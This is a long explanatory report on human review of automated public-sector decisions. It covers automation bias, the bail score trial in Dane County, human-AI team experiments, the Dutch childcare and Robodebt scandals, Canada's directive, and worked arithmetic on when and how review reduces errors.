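
### How errors get past a reviewer

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's bad advice, as when an officer approves its decision to refuse Carol even though her letter about the double shifts is in the file. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm.

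*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide their attention. People with several things to watch put less effort into checking a system that is usually right. The bias affects experts too, and according to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, it persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Green also describes police in London who were supposed to check matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

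People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If the officer's screen shows "£1,850: refuse" before it shows the payslips, he is likely to check whether the average was calculated correctly. It was, so he approves the refusal without asking whether the average should include December. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time, and another study in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

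A more accurate system can be harder to review because its errors are rare. If 3% of refusals are wrong, an officer who reviews 200 in a day has about six mistakes to catch, and may read dozens of correct refusals before reaching one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) quotes a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Boredom can set in quickly. The self-driving car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018 had driven itself for just under 20 minutes, which The Parliament Magazine says was long enough for its operator to stop supervising it. The car alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

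Reviewers also let more errors through when correcting them takes extra work. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check carbon-dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong figures. Paying a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

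A council could create the same problem by accident. Suppose an officer can approve a refusal with one click but needs ten minutes to overturn it. Overturning six refusals in a day would take an hour, in which he was supposed to check 25 other files.

Overturning a result can also expose the reviewer to more blame than upholding it. If he wrongly grants a claim the system refused, the mistake is his alone, whereas upholding a wrong refusal only repeats the system's mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame someone less for a harmful failure to act than for an equally harmful action. A reviewer who fears blame therefore has a reason to uphold a result he doubts.

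### Reviewers who override correct results

Some reviewers disagree with a system when they should follow it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Judges in several American jurisdictions often detain defendants whom a risk assessment recommends releasing, and Green reports that this has raised detention rates. He also cites studies in which judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. A judge can have a good reason to depart from a score, because the law may require her to consider factors other than the predicted risk. But such reasons seem unlikely to explain a consistent racial difference.

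In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found both failures in one experiment. In summer 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had.

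In results presented by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), participants followed a discriminatory "generic" AI as readily as a fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians. The EU Policy Lab concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

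But the professionals often departed from the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences influenced choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the AI did not make people's own bias worse, but human oversight did not remove that bias or the AI's.

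### A risk score in real bail hearings

Few experiments test this on real decisions. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe is the first randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges in real criminal cases. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or to require a cash deposit.

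Court staff calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but the judge received a printout of it only if the case number was even. The printout rated the person's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flagged a raised risk of violent crime. It also recommended a signature bond or cash bail, and listed the criminal history and age used to calculate the scores. Race and gender were not inputs. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

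Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The percentages below come from their counts:

| Judge's decision | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail where the score recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the score recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Any decision that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
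| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge did not see the algorithm's recommendation, the judge's decision still matched it in about 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The Catalan prison figures don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows how often staff there would have agreed with the program without seeing its result.

The judges rejected almost half of the score's recommendations for cash bail, so they did not simply defer to it. Bail data never show how people would have behaved under a decision the judge did not make, and Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work around that gap to find out whether the score helped judges decide better.

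Suppose 70 of every 100 people would behave well on a signature bond. Because cases are randomly assigned to be decided with or without the score, that number should be about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 50 of these 70 people without the score and to 55 with it, five more people in every 100 avoid an unnecessary bail demand when the judge has the score. To measure this difference, the researchers need to count only the people who received signature bonds and behaved well.

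Providing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Decisions based on the score alone would have been less accurate than the judge's for some outcomes, and would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The judge therefore added something the score lacked, but seeing the score did not make the judge any better at deciding when to reject it.

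*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports similar final results. Where the score put the risk of a new crime at 5 out of 6, 45% of people received signature bonds if the court saw the score and 58% if it did not. But 28% of people in cases with the score were involved in new crimes, compared with 27% in cases without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The score also did not change how often people missed court, how long they spent in jail or how racially fair the decisions were.

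Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The score did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail would have changed the behavior of only about 5% of those arrested. The trial therefore cannot show how judges would respond to a much better score, or to one that affected a more consequential decision. Still, its result is consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a literature review which finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

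An effect that is modest on average can still decide an individual case. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing in which the prosecutor wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The court official, Asmus, called it "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured the signature bond.

### When a human and an AI do better together

Across 106 experiments, people with AI advice made better decisions on average than people alone, but worse ones than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from these experiments, which were published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by how much individual results vary, so that tasks with different scores can be compared.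 By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Humans and AI together scored 0.64 higher than humans alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 on average when humans were better than the AI, but scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. The AI was equally accurate in both:

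| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Someone who can identify birds will notice when the AI misidentifies one, but someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has no good way to tell when the AI is wrong. This makes oversight difficult, since institutions often adopt a system because they consider it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it.

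Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average. This suggests that institutions can't count on explanations to make weak reviewers effective. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

Results varied widely around these averages, and many of the experiments used crowdworkers and artificial tasks. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final choice after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mostly about people deciding with AI help, not people supervising an AI's decisions. The experiments also needed a measurable right answer, which a decision about whether December was "untypical" may not have.

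### Newer experiments

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people still followed bad AI advice. In a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names or memberships signalled their race. Participants chose first without AI, then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people chose candidates of each race at equal rates without AI, but picked a biased AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

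Because those candidates were equally qualified, each choice could look reasonable on its own. The discrimination appears only in the totals across many vacancies, which a recruiter reviewing one shortlist cannot see. Even a conscientious reviewer can therefore miss this kind of error, so someone in the organisation has to check those totals.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely than the public's did. Their training may be the reason, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to West Point, and the cadets took part later than the public.

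In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic characteristics. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were also more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting everything. People who liked automation accepted more wrong suggestions. An employer that chooses its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers may therefore get the people least likely to find the AI's mistakes.

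None of these experiments shows how well people review the output of the newest AI systems. Beck and colleagues and the Washington researchers made up the AI's suggestions, and the AI in Gaudeul and colleagues' study was a small statistical model. Newer systems make fewer errors at many tasks, but they present their mistakes in fluent prose, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues makes advice more believable. The newer results refine the earlier findings but give no reason to think that reviewers have stopped missing errors.

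### When a human check gives false reassurance

Green's 2022 article examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe, which helps governments adopt those systems and avoid accountability for the harm they cause.

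Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the tool's limits and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the judge has to be able to tell when it is wrong.

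The Austrian employment service benefited from a similar ambiguity. It praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Such statements can increase public trust, since Aoki found that an assurance of human involvement has this effect, and people may then stop asking whether the system is any good.

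Green's second conclusion would hold even if every reviewer were perfect, because a reviewer only checks whether the system applied its aim correctly in each case. If the aim itself is unjust, good reviewing makes the system more accurate at pursuing it. His first conclusion, however, is too sweeping for some settings. In Dane County, the judges' decisions were better than the score's recommendations, and the judges rejected recommendations for cash bail far more often than recommendations for release.

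### Two public scandals

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay large sums. The authority used a risk model to score applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, found that these reviewers were not told why the model had flagged a file. The Dutch data-protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

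A reviewer who knew that nationality had contributed to the flag could have objected that it is no evidence of fraud. Reviewers who were told only that a file was high-risk had a reason to look harder for something wrong, and might take a missing signature or a small unpaid bill as confirmation. The authority also applied the law so strictly that a minor fault could cost a family its whole benefit. Better information about the flag would have helped, but reviewers would still have been applying a harsh rule.

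Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a royal commission reported on in 2023, removed people from an earlier stage. Staff had previously investigated mismatches between tax records and the income that benefit recipients declared, and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatches themselves. If they did not, the system spread their yearly income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

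Suppose a woman works for six months and earns A$26,000, then is unemployed for six months, when she claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. Averaging her earnings over the year makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was unemployed. An officer with her payslips would see that she owed nothing. Without that check, she has to find old payslips to disprove a debt that nobody has established.

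Bringing back the officer's check on individual files would have prevented many of these false debts. But government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that the method needed a change in the law, and only senior officials and ministers could have stopped the whole scheme.

### The person who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame.

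Green, citing Elish, describes a case in which people were blamed for a system's error. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time and the detective had not made the decision to use it.

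The detective could have looked for other evidence before the arrest, so Elish's term fits him less well than the council officer, who had less than two and a half minutes for each file and no real chance to notice the error. In both cases, blaming only the last person to handle the file leaves the cause of the error in place for the next reviewer.

### What successful reviewers had

The best-known case of reviewers catching errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about suspected child neglect receive a risk score for the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that a technical fault had produced wrong scores, and that staff overrode many of them. Staff also had the caller's allegation, which gave them a separate reason to think a score was too high or too low.

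The Dane County judges also had information that was not included in the score, such as the police account of the arrest. In Australia, some members of the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. They were independent of the department and could examine the law as well as the calculations. But the department did not appeal against these rulings or change its method, so the rulings helped few people beyond those who had appealed.

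People who classified birds well had the further advantage of being better at the task than the AI. The sceptics in Beck and colleagues' study were ready to believe that a suggestion might be wrong. No experiment has varied all these advantages together, so their relative importance is uncertain. In Carol's case, separate information is probably the most useful advantage, because an officer who phoned her could learn about the double shifts in a minute.

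## How can a decision process give people the human judgement they ask for?

A decision process comes closest to giving people the human judgement they ask for when officials spend their time on the cases an AI system would decide against someone and can learn something about those cases that the system did not know. Having officials quickly check every result instead can leave more errors than no review at all.

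### When does a human check reduce errors?

In an invented example, a benefits agency's AI system handles 10,000 claims. It wrongly refuses 800 and decides the rest correctly. A team of officials then checks every result.

Suppose the team catches 30% of the 800 errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions. It leaves 560 errors and adds 184, so 744 claims end up wrong. A weaker team that catches 20% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct decisions leaves 640 errors and adds 276, so 916 claims end up wrong, compared with 800 if there were no review.

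Review reduces the number of errors only if the team corrects more of them than it creates. If *c* is the share of errors it catches and *w* is the share of correct decisions it overturns, then:

800 × *c* > 9,200 × *w*

Dividing both sides by 800 gives *c* > 11.5 × *w*, so the catch rate must be more than 11.5 times the rate of wrongful overrides. A team that overturns 2% of correct decisions has to catch more than 23% of the errors, and a team that overturns 3% has to catch more than 34.5%.

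This requirement gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the agency halves the system's errors to 400, the ratio rises from 11.5 to 24 (9,600 divided by 400). The stronger team would now leave 472 errors, more than the AI alone, although its officials are no worse at their job. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wants institutions to re-evaluate human oversight whenever they update a system. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) explains that a change in the system can make earlier staff training obsolete. The rising ratio is another reason to re-evaluate. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that institutions must keep assessing how effective human control is, because oversight that fails could make things worse for the people affected.

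The main burden of human review is the time it takes. At five minutes a case, checking all 10,000 claims takes about 833 hours, or half a year's work for one official. At 30 minutes a case it takes 5,000 hours, or about three officials for a year. To remove as many errors per hour, the longer review would have to remove 336, six times the 56 that the stronger team removed at five minutes a case. That is plausible if officials use the extra time to phone claimants, but less so if they only spend longer reading the same payslips.

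The agency can save most of those hours by not reviewing claims the AI grants. All 800 errors in this example are refusals, so officials who check grants can only add errors. Suppose the system refused 3,000 claims, 2,200 of them correctly. If the team reviews only refusals, the break-even ratio falls from 11.5 to 2.75 (2,200 correct refusals divided by 800 wrong ones), and even the weaker team is better than no review.

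Another option is to review only the decisions that people appeal. Suppose 80 of the 800 people whom the AI wrongly refused appeal, along with 110 of those it rightly refused. If an official spends half an hour on each appeal and judges 80% of them correctly, he corrects 64 errors and wrongly grants 22 claims.

| Arrangement | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 800 |
| Stronger team checks every result for 5 minutes | 833 | 744 |
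| Weaker team checks every result for 5 minutes | 833 | 916 |
| Stronger team checks refusals for 5 minutes | 250 | 604 |
| Weaker team checks refusals for 5 minutes | 250 | 706 |
| An official hears appeals for 30 minutes | 95 | 758 |

Appeals are cheap and bring in new facts, but even a perfect appeal officer would leave 720 errors uncorrected because the people affected never appealed. Some of them won't realise that the refusal was wrong, and others will lack the time, confidence or English to challenge it. The agency can reach some of these people by using successful appeals to look for similar errors. If Carol wins her appeal, the agency could search its records for everyone else whose income jumped in a single month and reopen their claims.

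Reviewing only refusals works less well where the AI also makes mistakes in people's favour. Wrongly granting a benefit costs public money, and wrongly releasing someone on parole may endanger others, so a parole board would need to check releases as well.

### Which cases should go to a human?

Canada's federal government ties the human role to a decision's impact. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must assess a system before using it for decisions about members of the public. The secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department reduces it, and the answers place the system at one of four levels:

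| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | As for Level I |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | Humans intervene at specific points and make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | As for Level III |

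This is the 2023 wording. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring among the main changes, but mentions no change to the human role. The government's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the human final decision at the top two levels and proposed that humans there review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. At the lower levels, staff would help with quality assurance and could override decisions.

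The directive avoids a weakness of the European and British rules, which let an organisation escape most duties by involving a human. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the rules by adding an official who clicks through approvals.

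But the level is assigned to the whole system, and the stakes can vary widely between people. A department might place housing benefit at Level II because it can pay arrears, but Carol could still lose her home after a refusal. Departments also complete their own assessments, which gives them a reason to choose answers that lead to a lower level. Publishing the results and requiring expert review above Level I make this harder to hide.

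Complexity is another reason to involve a human, besides impact. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) suggests that AI can take over routine tasks so that officials can concentrate on complex decisions that need human judgement. The paper is conceptual and does not test how well this works. The main difficulty is that somebody has to recognise the complex cases, because a system that only calculates averages would classify Carol's claim as routine.

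An agency could use several signals to send a refusal to an official:

- The claimant's income is close to the limit. Carol is only £50 over it.
- One month differs sharply from the others. Her December income was 70% higher than her income in October or November.
- The claimant says that something about the period was unusual.
- A random draw selects the case, so that officials also see refusals that raised no suspicion.

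A programmer has to foresee signals such as income close to the limit or an unusual month. The claimant's statement can bring in facts that nobody anticipated, though she has to know what to mention. Random selection finds few errors, but it can reveal a kind that the other methods miss.

### Should the official judge before seeing the AI's output?

An official who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it. If she records her own view before seeing it, her view is independent of the AI's, and any disagreement between the two views shows which files need a closer look.

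There is only indirect evidence that decisions improve when officials make their own judgement before seeing the system's output. Anchoring is well established, but its effect can be small when officials have other information. In the Dane County bail trial, judges who saw the score agreed with it only slightly more often, so making them decide first would have changed few decisions. The order might matter more for a benefits officer who has 200 files to clear and only the system's output to guide him.

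Judging first also takes longer, because the official has to work through the whole file. Reviewing the 3,000 refusals at 30 minutes each would take 1,500 hours. And an official who has committed to an answer may defend it even when the AI is right.

It would take less work for her to judge only what the AI cannot. She could look at the payslips and any letter from the claimant, record whether any of the months looks untypical, and only then see the recommendation. She would consider December before learning that the system recommends refusal, and she wouldn't have to redo its arithmetic.

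Whether the assessor can disagree for a good reason depends on what else the screen shows. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises guidance from July 2025 under which human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. Carol's letter should therefore appear next to the average, not on page six.

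The EDPS recommends plain-language summaries of the system's reasoning, together with a confidence score for its output. That score could mislead the official in Carol's case, because the system can give her £1,850 average the highest possible score even if December shouldn't count. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no clear benefit from showing people such scores.

The EDPS also wants the screen to hide sensitive data that the official does not need. An official can check payslips without knowing a claimant's nationality, but should still know whether the model used nationality. Reviewers in the Dutch childcare benefits affair did not know this. The screen can list the factors that influenced a result and hide the claimant's own details where they are irrelevant.

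### Who gives the reasons, and how does Carol reach them?

The official who settles a case should write down the reason, because doing so makes her find one. How much the software helps her depends on its type. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five types of AI system, from rules that people write by hand to "black-box", general-purpose and agentic systems. When a hand-written rule produces a refusal, an official can find the line that caused it. With less transparent models, the available explanation may only approximate what the model did, so an official who repeats it may give Carol a reason that did not determine the result.

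A clear rule can still have effects that the people who wrote it did not foresee. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave. An official can explain such a refusal by reciting the rule without considering whether it makes sense in that person's case.

Under Canada's 2024 draft, departments that refuse someone a benefit in a decision above the lowest impact level should tell them which main factors led to the system's output and how officers used it. Carol's letter could do this in three sentences: "The system calculated your average income as £1,850. I checked whether any of the three months was untypical and found nothing in your file to show this. If one was, please call me on this number." Carol would then know what to tell the official.

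If these sentences take two minutes to write, writing them for 3,000 refusals adds 100 hours of work. Officials should have to write a reason whether they uphold or overturn a result, since Beck and colleagues found that people let more errors through when only corrections took extra work. Officials can easily evade this requirement by using a standard paragraph or having the AI draft the text. An auditor can look for this by comparing letters and checking whether they mention anything specific to the claimant.

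Carol also needs to reach someone. Canada's draft says that ways to challenge a decision should be "timely, effective, and easy to access". An appeal form that takes nine weeks to process would not be timely, even if the official who reads it is excellent.

The agency may do better to ask claimants before refusing. It could message each of the 3,000 people to say that it expects to refuse the claim, show the three monthly figures and ask whether any of them was unusual. If 600 people replied and each reply took ten minutes, this would take 100 hours. Carol would not need to appeal, and claimants would get some of the hearing that people value. Those who do not read the message would gain nothing, so it cannot replace a review of refusals.

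Laux argues that public bodies should disclose whether human involvement is real or only apparent, whether the human overseers used AI themselves, and how well those overseers performed in tests. An agency with a poor record might lose trust by publishing it, but that trust would have been misplaced.

### Laux's checks on the overseers

The proposal to publish test results is part of what Laux calls "institutionalised distrust". He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy partly because its institutions are designed on the assumption that those in power may fail. Elections, courts and the separation of powers limit the damage an office-holder can do. Laux wants human oversight of AI to be designed on the same assumption, since overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

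He separates overseers who influence the original decision, such as a judge who receives a risk score, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeal body. His six principles could lead the benefits agency to take the following measures:

| Principle | What the agency could do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Test whether its officials improve on the AI's decisions before relying on them | No agreed right answer exists for many questions of fairness |
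| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditor every few years | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Have several officials judge a case | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
| Limited competence of institutions | Let several expert bodies check one another | Each body needs enough expertise to do so |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let claimants appeal and take legal action over failed oversight | Claimants need to know how the oversight worked |
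| Transparency | Publish how the review works and how well officials do | Publication achieves little if ordinary people cannot understand it |

Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives. He is less confident that they will improve competence, and thinks that changing auditors regularly might reduce it. His proposals are theoretical, so they show where an institution could add a check but not how many errors the check would prevent.

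The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects or a serious impact on people's rights. Whether a second reviewer helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose two officials as good as the stronger team each read all 3,000 refusals. If either of them can overturn a refusal, 479 errors remain, compared with 604 for a single official. If both must agree, 729 remain, because they rarely catch the same error. The agency pays for 500 hours of work under either rule.

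These figures assume that the two officials make their mistakes independently. If neither of them sees Carol's letter, both will miss the double shifts. Laux adds that two people are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their judgement, and suggests at least three if the aim is competence. A second official may still help guard against a colleague with bad motives.

### How can an institution tell whether review is real?

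An agency can test its officials by planting errors among the real cases. It might add 100 invented claims that the system appears to have wrongly refused and count how many of these errors the officials catch. The EDPS recommends running such tests regularly and recording accuracy and speed, provided the tests do not harm anyone or interfere with the officials' work. If officials catch 30 of the 100, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between 21% and 39%. With only 20 planted claims, the range would be about twice as wide.

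Planted errors can make officials look better than they are. The errors may be too obvious, officials may learn to recognise invented claimants, or a manager may tell them that a test is under way. An official can also score well by overturning everything that looks slightly odd, so the agency has to plant correct refusals too and count how many the official overturns.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. As with Tom's job application, it can expose rubber-stamping but cannot prove that a review was careful, because an official can leave a file open while doing something else. If the agency sets a minimum of four minutes, the software will record four minutes for every case, including simple ones that an experienced official could settle properly in two.

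The override rate, which is the share of the AI's results that officials overturn, is a misleading measure of how well they review claims. When both teams checked all 10,000 claims, the stronger team overturned 424 results (4.2%) and the weaker team 436 (4.4%). A manager who saw only these rates would think the teams equally good, although the stronger team reduced the number of errors and the weaker team increased it.

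About 57% of the stronger team's overrides were right, compared with 37% of the weaker team's. The agency can use this share to apply the break-even rule more simply. If every error counts equally, review helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. Auditors can estimate the share by deciding a sample of the overturned cases again.

Auditors need to see a sample of the results officials left unchanged as well as the overrides, because overrides do not show which errors officials missed. The EDPS gives the example of auditing 10% of decision logs and wants the sample to include both positive and negative outcomes. Auditors who read only the logged file may repeat the officials' mistakes. Phoning some claimants could reveal facts that were never in the file.

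The EDPS also recommends testing how officials decide without the AI. If they would refuse 75% of the claims the system refused, but refuse 99% of similar claims once they see that the system also refused those, they are probably deferring to it in many cases.

Successful appeals expose errors that no internal audit would find, because the claimant brings new evidence. But the success rate depends on who appeals. If half of all appeals succeed, the original review may be poor, or the agency may have discouraged all but the strongest cases. Few appeals may mean that people accept the decisions, or that they cannot find the appeal form. An agency that wants its record to look better could make appealing harder, or give in to determined claimants before their appeals are decided.

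Managers add to these problems when they turn a measure into a target. If they demand a 5% override rate, officials can reach it by overturning borderline cases at random. If they punish wrong overrides, officials are safest upholding every decision. The EDPS creates this risk by asking institutions to set performance indicators for oversight, including the override rate, and report them to management. It also recommends that institutions look for the cause of failures instead of scapegoating, and that officials be able to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal. Staff have less reason to manipulate a measure if the agency uses it to find faults in the process rather than to rank them.

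### Speed, attention and what people will accept

Careful review makes people wait. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight, and breaks for those who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. An official who reviews 200 refusals a day finishes all 3,000 in 15 working days. If the agency limits him to 30 a day so that he can read them properly, he needs 100 working days. The agency then has to hire more reviewers or let claimants wait for months.

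The agency could reduce this conflict by reserving human review for refusals. It could pay the 7,000 claims that the AI grants overnight and spend the 833 hours needed to review every claim for five minutes on the 3,000 refusals instead. Each refusal would then get nearly 17 minutes, enough to read the file and make a short phone call. Only people whom the system would otherwise have refused immediately would wait longer.

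Little is known about how long people would wait for a human decision, or what they would pay for one. In the polls on hiring, parole and loans, people said who should decide without having to consider a delay or a price. The closest evidence comes from the British experiment by Horvath and colleagues, in which a higher fee for a parking permit put people off far more than a large human role in the decision attracted them. This suggests that many people would give up some human involvement to save money, but the experiment did not test waiting times.

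A survey could ask people to weigh speed against human involvement by choosing between an overnight AI decision with a right to phone an official, an AI decision within two weeks with an official reviewing any refusal, and a caseworker's decision in nine weeks. An agency could learn more by offering claimants these options and recording what they choose, but it would have to interpret the choices carefully. If Carol is behind on her rent, she may take the overnight decision because she cannot wait, even if she would much prefer a caseworker.
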